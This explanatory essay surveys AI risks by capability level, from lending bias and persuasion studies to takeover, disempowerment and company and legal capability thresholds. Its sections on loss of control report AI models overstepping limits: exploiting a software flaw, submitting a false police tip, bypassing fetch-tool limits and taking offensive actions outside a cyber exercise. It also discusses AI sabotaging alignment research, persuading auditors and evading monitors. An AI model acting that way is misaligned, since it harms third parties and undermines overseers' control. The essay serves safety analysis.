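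To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then gradually involve a user more until it succeeded often enough. If the pass mark were 80%, an agent that completed 60% of its tasks alone, 70% when a user could approve its actions and 85% when it could ask for advice would be placed at the consultant level. This test partly undoes the separation that Feng and colleagues want, because an agent may need help either because it was designed that way or because it is bad at the job, so an unreliable agent built to run unattended could get a reassuringly low rating.

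*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) avoids this by rating an agent's capability separately from the autonomy an organisation allows it. The capability rating informs the decision about autonomy but doesn't settle it.

Limiting an agent's autonomy by design also works only if the agent stays within those limits and the user can judge the actions they approve. Feng and colleagues ask how to detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions. A superintelligence whose plans nobody could follow would be harder to supervise, because even an attentive user might approve something disastrous. So it is easier to treat autonomy as a free design choice in weak systems than in very strong ones.

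### The level Google DeepMind assumes

Researchers can also use capability levels to decide what to leave out of their work. To keep its scope clear, the report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that people will solve safety and alignment well enough. Google DeepMind's main paper on AGI safety is more specific about the capability level it assumes and the risks it postpones.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider "Exceptional AGI", their new name for Virtuoso AGI. Such a system would match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They chose this level partly for illustration. They don't think all the risks will emerge at any one level, because different harms require different abilities.

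Shah and colleagues also limit the paper to severe harm, meaning harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They don't set an exact threshold, but a self-driving car crash is below it and human extinction is well above it. They think that for most risks developers should release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them, but that severe harm requires precautions in advance. During the Manhattan Project, for example, physicists had to show by calculation that a nuclear weapon would not ignite the atmosphere.

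Among severe harms, Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes, such as an AI burning out a power line that it doesn't know needs maintenance, because they expect ordinary engineering practices to make severe accidents of this kind unlikely. They also leave out structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions.

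The assumed capability level narrows the scope further. The paper covers chatbots, agents and systems that do AI research much as people do. It also covers concepts people can't easily understand, as long as the system is only moderately more capable than its overseers. It postpones the new risks that superintelligence would bring and the risk of an AI editing its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

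The DeepMind paper also postpones "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while running that its goals change. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues judged that models were far from able to learn in this way, and recommended watching for signs of change. In 2021 Shah had described the alignment problem as covering everything from roughly human-level systems to wildly superintelligent ones, so the paper's plan addresses only part of the problem as he defined it then.

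The plan depends on five assumptions. Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep using broadly the current methods, and see no reason for AI to stop at human ability. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers could apply quickly. They also think AI could speed up its own development by automating research. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that capabilities won't jump suddenly if the computing power and research effort behind them grow gradually.

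Continuity makes it reasonable to postpone work on risks, because researchers should see a new danger coming. But progress is assumed to be continuous relative to inputs, not time. Suppose AI takes one step forward each time its inputs double, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes about 23 days, which gives researchers little time to prepare for the next step even though progress has been continuous.

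Shah and colleagues answer that AI can speed up safety research too, because safety research shares many tasks with other AI research, such as running experiments. In the longer term, they hope each generation of aligned systems will help align the next. In Shlegeris's account, the same hope led some researchers to concentrate on systems slightly smarter than people. Shah and colleagues add that this works only if the earlier systems really are aligned. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned system from doing severe harm, but they can't make it try its best at alignment research, and people might not notice if it sabotaged the work.

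Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try challenges this part of the plan. If some problems appear only once a system is able to take over, a risk that researchers had put off addressing could arrive without the warning they were counting on, even if capabilities grow smoothly.

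## Five concerns followed from weak systems to superintelligence

A tiered definition works only if people can say which harms matter at each capability level. Morris and colleagues tried to identify these harms by listing example risks beside each level. Such a list suits harms that depend on one new ability, but most of the harms people argue about exist at several levels and change as systems improve. For example, a bank's lending program can be unfair whether it is simple or highly capable, though for different reasons.

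### Bias

A system can be biased with hardly any capability. A program that only adds up points from a form can treat one group of applicants worse than another. Whether this bias shrinks as the program becomes more capable depends on what caused it.

Suppose a bank lends in two districts, North and South, whose residents are equally likely to repay (all the numbers here are invented). The bank has records of 100,000 loans in North but 500 in South, so the program that screens its applicants is worse at recognising good borrowers in South. It rejects 15% of good applicants there, compared with 5% in North. The bank loses money by turning away good customers, so it has a reason to fix the problem, and more data or a better program would help.

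Now suppose the bank has plenty of data, but its staff in North used to overlook payments that were a few days late, while staff in South recorded every one. Borrowers in both districts paid equally promptly, yet the records show late payments on 10% of loans in North and 20% in South. A better program would predict the records more accurately, so it would more confidently rate South as riskier. A very capable system might work out that the two districts recorded late payments differently, but only if something prompted it to check.

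A bank's aims can also make its lending unfair. If it wants to earn as much interest as possible, it may charge more to people who are unlikely to compare offers, many of whom may be old or poorly educated. Identifying these people takes a capable program, so this kind of unfairness gets worse as systems improve. Deleting race and gender from the data also becomes less effective, because a better model can infer them more reliably from the data that remains.

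The risks of AI agents also depend on how much control people give them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) count inaccuracy and inconsistency in the underlying language model as risks at every level of autonomy, and argue that more autonomy makes them worse. Agents don't get hungry or moody, so they may treat people more evenly than human staff do, but they reproduce biases in the human writing they learned from. Treating everyone the same can also disadvantage people who need more help, such as loan applicants who struggle with the form but get the same ten minutes with an agent as everyone else.

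Some unfairness doesn't show up in a system's decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that some notions of algorithmic discrimination depend on how an algorithm works as well as on what it produces. A program could lower applicants' scores for their race and raise them for living in a district where most people are of that race, and average rejection rates might still be equal across races. A superintelligence would probably make few honest mistakes about borrowers, so any unfairness that remained would mostly come from its own aims or its owners'.

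### Mistakes and persuasion

As systems improve, they should spread less misinformation by mistake, but they may also get better at persuading people on purpose.

Mitchell and colleagues observe that language models produce incorrect information that looks correct, and that one error in a long task can lead to others. Even without such knock-on effects, it is easy to overestimate progress. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a 50-step task is

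1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If developers halve the error rate and users respond by giving the agent tasks of 100 steps, the chance that a finished task contains a mistake is still about 39%.

Persuasion depends less on being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or model trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

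The human persuaders had considerable advantages. Hackenburg and colleagues found 87 skilled amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. A later experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group (points) |
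|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters had eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by no more than chance could explain.

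The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

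Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A model that makes mistakes can therefore still be very persuasive, and the people it persuades are unlikely to catch the mistakes.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. This is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because giving some pence to a children's charity is a mild example of acting against one's own interests.

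When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

All these participants had agreed to talk with someone trying to persuade them or with a control partner. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people come to a chatbot for other reasons. They built a chatbot and paid American voters to use it for four weeks so that the voters would get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

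One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation about basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues treated one survey question, about paying everyone $1,500 a month, as if it were a vote. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support by about 1 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, and the effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large.

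The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the site. The arguments had little effect on people who saw them, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

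A determined company might have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. But the researchers deliberately chose a subject on which most people don't have firm opinions, and they expect even smaller effects on a more divisive one.

The two studies are compatible because AI is very persuasive in long conversations about a subject, but people rarely have such conversations with it in everyday use. This is more reassuring for ordinary users than for the people who oversee AI, because an engineer who asks a model to explain its own suspicious behaviour has started the kind of long, focused conversation in which AI persuades best. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. A superintelligence might be much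 better at this, though nobody can test that now.

### Misuse and the help a model adds

Misuse also begins below human level, since a criminal can use a fairly weak chatbot to write phishing emails. The danger depends on what someone can do with the model that they couldn't do without it, which researchers often call "uplift". A model that explains what is in every university textbook adds little to what a malicious chemist could already do, so what a model knows is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

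Researchers can measure uplift by randomly giving some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing how well each group does at a harmless task that needs similar skills. The donation experiment similarly compared AI with the best alternative a fundraiser already had. Using AI would gain a charity 14.7 pence per conversation if it already employed canvassers, and the full 21.3 pence if it had none.

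A fraudster asking for money is in much the same position as the charity. The figures suggest that AI helps people with the least skill or staff most, at least for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that scams and influence campaigns have long been limited by the number of people available to run them, and that AI could change this. The result may not carry over to weapons, because building one takes materials and practical laboratory skills that a chatbot can't supply by writing quickly.

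A model also has to comply, or an attacker has to get past its safeguards. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic let its models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operate a computer. In some settings the models were more susceptible to misuse, and knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. The tests show that training a model to refuse doesn't always work, but not how useful the help would have been to an attacker.

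At higher levels of capability, misuse could get worse because developers succeed in making systems do what people want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that preventing misalignment can conflict with preventing misuse. They define AGI as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. Such a system might take power for itself if it had aims its designers didn't intend. But if it faithfully carried out its operators' wishes, it would be more useful to operators who wanted to take power themselves, perhaps by manipulating a population into accepting them as leaders.

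Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inevitable. In principle, developers could align a system in ways that don't help people misuse it, but many current techniques plausibly do make misuse easier. They recommend making systems robust, using technical controls that don't rely on a system having good aims, and above all governing AI well.

Their argument concerns future systems and only partly fits the agents of 2026. Misalignment and misuse can get worse together, because an agent that works around restrictions is less obedient than a careful owner would like but might be more useful to a thief.

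### Loss of control on a small scale

In October 2026 Anthropic described several minor cases of such behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, its Claude models had

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- got hold of data that required an access token or a fee
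- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact and considered them much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September.

One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July it was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

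Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a small-scale version of what MIRI expects from any system that is good at long tasks. Nothing in these cases suggests that Claude had an aim beyond finishing the task.

More serious cases happened during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

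In a takeover, by contrast, a system would have to pursue something beyond its task, probably hide what it was doing, and keep going when people tried to stop it. Anthropic found none of this when it assessed the incidents it reported in September, which also happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude kept trying to solve the exercise it had been given, although in some cases it tried to stop the task. It never tried to work with other agents or conceal the evidence.

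People could also still correct the system, so these cases fall short of loss of control. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Some details are less reassuring. When Anthropic edited the record of one of the September incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Shlegeris expected more competent systems to do less harm through misunderstanding, but this model understood at least part of the danger and continued. People also have to notice a failure before they can correct it, and the Philadelphia police didn't hear about the false tip until October, nearly 12 weeks after Claude sent it.

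Persistence is more dangerous in a more capable agent, because it can find more ways around a restriction. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much control people hand over to them. Their scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code beyond the limits its developers set. They argue that nobody should develop the last kind, because it could override human control. An agent that uses a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server comes close to that level.

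People can also lose control of systems that never disobey. If a hospital dismissed the staff who knew how to run its emergency department without AI, it could still switch the AI off, but patients might die if it did. A whole society could come to depend on AI in the same way, and some researchers think this could eventually lead to extinction.

### Extinction with and without a takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. Many writers associate extinction only with superintelligence and treat the harms of weaker systems as a different subject, which Kasirzadeh says overlooks this possibility. The paper gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that the ethical problems raised by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious".

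Kasirzadeh calls the familiar story "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event, such as the creation of a paperclip maximiser, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas is trivial but the total may do irreversible damage.

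The argument uses ideas from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another. A small fault can spread through connected systems, as when one failed power station overloads the next. It can also grow as it spreads, for instance when one AI system treats another's mistake as fact and builds on it. Once the damage passes some threshold, a minor event can tip the whole system into a different state. Kasirzadeh focuses mainly on connections between the economy, politics and the military.

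As an illustration, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fake content is so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to create deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens closely, which makes people trust them less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. None of these problems would end civilisation on its own, but together they might leave it unable to cope with the next crisis.

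A calculation with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose a country has three safeguards against a dangerous epidemic: honest public information, working hospitals and a government that people trust. The epidemic causes a collapse only if all three fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of collapse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If AI raises one safeguard's chance of failure to 50%, the chance of collapse rises to 0.5%. If it does the same to all three, the chance rises to 12.5%, 125 times the original figure. Someone who studied each problem separately would badly underestimate the danger.

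The calculation depends on the damage lasting, but societies also repair themselves. They might improve their defences against fake content as quickly as AI improves the fakes. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but expects an overall decline. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds are. It is easier to show that AI is damaging public debate than that the damage is bringing a collapse closer.

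Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slow route that doesn't depend on a collapse. It matches a scenario Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell set out in 2023. Competition pushes companies and other institutions to automate, because automated ones work faster. They then prefer to deal with other automated companies, since people would slow the deals down. Eventually the automated industries can supply everything they need themselves, and the economy no longer depends on people. Critch and Russell say this leads to the death of humanity.

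At present, a company that ignores people's needs will lose its workers and customers, and a government that lets its population starve will lose its taxpayers and soldiers. If machines filled all these roles, people would lose much of their bargaining power. They might still have laws and votes, but their food would depend on land, water and energy that the automated economy could put to other uses. This could happen without any system seizing power, and every step could be legal and profitable.

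*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the two accounts, points out that both assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is questionable in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because attacks on power grids and a failing economy would make it harder to build data centres and pay for research, so AI might stop improving before the damage became irreversible. The assumption is less of a problem for gradual disempowerment, in which the economy keeps working and may even grow.

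Neither slow route requires superintelligence, but both require AI more capable than loan scorers. An economy that ran without people would need roughly human-level AI, able to do nearly every job about as well as people can. Some of the disruptions Kasirzadeh describes, such as fake content, require much less capable AI.

The two routes would also lead to different outcomes. An irreversible collapse of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe, but some people might survive it. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore supports linking weaker systems to existential risk more than to literal extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* more directly challenges the habit of discussing extinction only in connection with superintelligence. Neither kind of catastrophe has happened, so the case for each still rests on argument and analogy, as does the case for a sudden takeover.

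### The concerns level by level

The table summarises how each concern changes. People have already observed much of the first column, and they have observed some of the second because the agents of 2026 match or beat people at some tasks. The last column is prediction.

| Concern | Below human level | Roughly human level | Superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Errors about groups with little data; unfair records and aims | Fewer errors, but the system is better at finding people to exploit | Mostly depends on the system's aims or its owners' |
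| Misinformation | Frequent mistakes; cheap mass-produced lies | Fewer mistakes per step but longer tasks; AI out-argues experts in text | The system might persuade its own overseers |
| Misuse | Criminals work faster and more cheaply | Unskilled people get expert help | Whoever controls the system might dominate everyone else |
| Loss of control | People trust outputs they don't check | Agents work around restrictions; institutions can't manage without them | People may be unable to stop the system |
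| Extinction | No direct route, but AI may weaken defences against other disasters | Catastrophic misuse; an economy that no longer needs people | Sudden takeover, as well as the slower routes |

### One lending system at three levels

The bank in the earlier example can also show how the concerns change within a single use of AI.

At the lowest level, the bank's program reads a form and gives each applicant a score. The main concern is bias. The bank can compare rejection rates in North and South, check how its staff kept the records, and reconsider the applicants it turned down. Misuse is also possible. For example, an employee could tell dishonest applicants which answers produce a good score. If loan officers stop questioning the scores, that is a mild loss of control, but the bank can tell them to resume questioning them the next morning.

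At roughly human level, the bank uses an agent that handles the whole loan, from interviewing applicants and checking their documents to setting the interest rate and answering complaints. It makes fewer mistakes about people in South, but it can also work out during an interview who is desperate enough to accept a bad rate. The agent can easily bring up loans because customers come to it to talk about borrowing, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot had trouble finding chances to mention basic income. If the bank rewards the agent for larger loans, the agent may talk people into debts they can't afford.

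The agent might also work around restrictions. For example, if a credit register charges a fee that the bank hasn't approved, the agent might find another way to get the data. If somebody notices, the bank can block the agent's access and apologise to the register. Switching the agent off is harder if the bank has dismissed its loan officers, because the bank would then have to stop lending.

This one agent could not cause extinction. But suppose that every bank has one, and that they all prefer to lend to automated companies, which supply perfect records and reply within a second. Each loan is sensible, and no agent has disobeyed anyone. Over the years, more of the economy's money goes to businesses that employ nobody, and people find it harder to borrow for a house or a shop. That would be a step towards the outcome *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about, and a regulator who inspected the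 banks one at a time could easily miss it.

Finally, suppose the bank's system is superintelligent and its goal is to collect as much interest as possible. It understands fair lending better than any lawyer, so it makes no careless mistakes about people in South. But it might persuade politicians to weaken the bankruptcy laws, or buy the companies that employ its borrowers and take repayments out of their wages. On MIRI's argument, it would also have a reason to stop the bank's directors from changing its goal. If the directors kept control, they would have enormous power over everyone who needed credit. In either case, a regulator could compare rejection rates in North and South and find nothing wrong.

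## Capability tiers in company policies and in law

A regulator who wanted to keep a bank's lending safe would need different rules for a loan scorer, an agent and a superintelligence. AI companies and lawmakers have begun to write rules that vary with capability. Most of these rules use capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. It matters which harms have a threshold, because thresholds influence what developers test for and spend money on.

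### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program was ASL-1 because it posed no real risk of catastrophe, and the chatbots of the time were ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

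Anthropic has since abandoned most of this scheme. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term for groups of safeguards, so that it could match safeguards to particular abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to work out the tests for each level by the time it had built a model at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model can be expert in biology but mediocre at hacking.

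Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. It uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only to describe the safeguards on existing models, and it sets out four thresholds for more capable models.

| Threshold | What would meet it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model |
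| New chemical and biological weapons | AI replaces the few world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise governments on detecting the threat |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | AI has enough access, autonomy and skill at deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them |
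| Automated research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Record and check all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test alignment systematically and get outside review |

Anthropic no longer lists the exact safeguards that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It recommends that developers make a strong argument, similar to a safety case, that the risk at each threshold is low. This leaves room for safeguards that nobody has invented yet. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

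Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one, which takes more than doubling the yearly gain. If in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. At double speed, the gain in one year would have to be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, since doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the results.

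Anthropic believes it has met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic disclosed this in a stock-market filing on 10 November, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. The nonprofit evaluator METR had already said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly met the threshold by July, though it agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

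Anthropic's plan for this threshold doesn't include a pause, but its policy lets it pause whenever it thinks it should. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause was firmer. It dropped that commitment because total risk depends on every developer, and if careful companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development. It now promises to delay only in limited cases, such as when it has a model past the automated-research threshold, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that the risk is contained.

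Anthropic's obligations at a threshold therefore depend on its competitors as well as its model. A model is no less dangerous because a rival has built one too, but Anthropic could be right that stopping alone would not make the world safer. It admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure which case applies.

Two of the four thresholds concern the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons. The other two are mainly about loss of control, although faster research could also make misuse worse. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own. Extinction falls under Anthropic's idea of catastrophic risk, which includes "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Bias and misinformation have no threshold. Anthropic deals with other harms through its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on AI's effects on society.

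### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model, during development as well.

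Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI had started adding safeguards before it was sure that Astra was Critical. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that the model might be. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power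 as the work being monitored.

The same announcement covered a two-week pause in some training, which OpenAI attributed to both Astra's abilities and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also said it needed to go beyond its current framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organizes safeguards by stage. Researchers first contain models in isolated environments. OpenAI then tests the models' alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and after release it protects against large-scale misuse and misalignment. This approach partly addresses the problem that the agent escapes raised for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it treats use inside a company as a source of risk.

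### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. Its highest level was for a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on using its models for political campaigns and lobbying, and monitoring for violations.

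OpenAI's criteria help explain the decision. OpenAI gives a risk a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. Political propaganda is old, and its effects usually build up slowly. Biased lending is often easy to measure, but it is also old, and a bank can often reconsider rejected applicants. The criteria therefore favour tracking weapons, cyberattacks and runaway self-improvement.

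In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back into its policies under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. It is one of four risks covered by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet new legal requirements. The other three are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework.

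Three of the four risks have tiers. For loss of control, which OpenAI describes as still largely exploratory, the tiers rise roughly as follows:

- In Tier 1, a model can complete complicated tasks but falls short of an expert. It deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it to.
- In Tier 2, it does long projects about as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by people who monitor its written reasoning.
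- In Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control.

The section on tiers has a heading for harmful manipulation but defines no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release is probably a better defence than testing them beforehand. The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives this some support, because a test of persuasive skill alone would not have predicted how little their covert chatbot achieved.

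But Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI's persuasive skill with that of elite debaters, so a test is possible. Monitoring after release also can't stop a model from persuading its own developers to release it. The loss-of-control tiers mention the related dangers of deception and evading monitors, but not persuasion.

### The EU's two scales

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems by what people use them for, and separately classifies general-purpose models, mainly by how capable they are.

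The Act bans the uses at the top of its scale, such as manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The next tier, "high-risk" uses, includes deciding who can get a loan, choosing among job applicants and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly face transparency rules. For example, people must normally be able to tell that they are talking to a machine.

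The loan scorer and the triage program are therefore both high-risk, even though neither is very capable. The Act still excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, because it doesn't count them as AI. Its rules would apply to a program that learned a points formula from past loans, but not to the same formula written by a bank clerk.

Discrimination belongs mainly on this scale. Developers of high-risk systems must look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination, keep records, and make human oversight possible. In the earlier lending example, they would have good reason to check whether staff in North and South recorded late payments in the same way. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for lending and similar uses.

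The EU AI Act has a separate scale for general-purpose models. Their developers must generally document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. A model counts as having "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

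A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. An imaginary model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which puts it just over the limit. Operations are easier to count than abilities, but how well they indicate capability is a separate problem.

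Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, requires every developer who signs it to assess four risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four, including manipulation, which probably reappeared in an OpenAI policy because of European rules.

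Bias could also count as a systemic risk, because the Act's definition covers serious effects on fundamental rights. But it isn't one of the four, so developers have more discretion over whether to include it.

Both scales can apply to one product. If a bank builds a lending agent on a general-purpose model, the model's developer is responsible for systemic risk, and the lending rules apply to the finished agent. The lending rules also cover small scoring programs, which the UK government's 2023 discussion paper left out.

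### California's 50 deaths

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the imaginary model above would fall well short of it. The law does not sort uses into tiers. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

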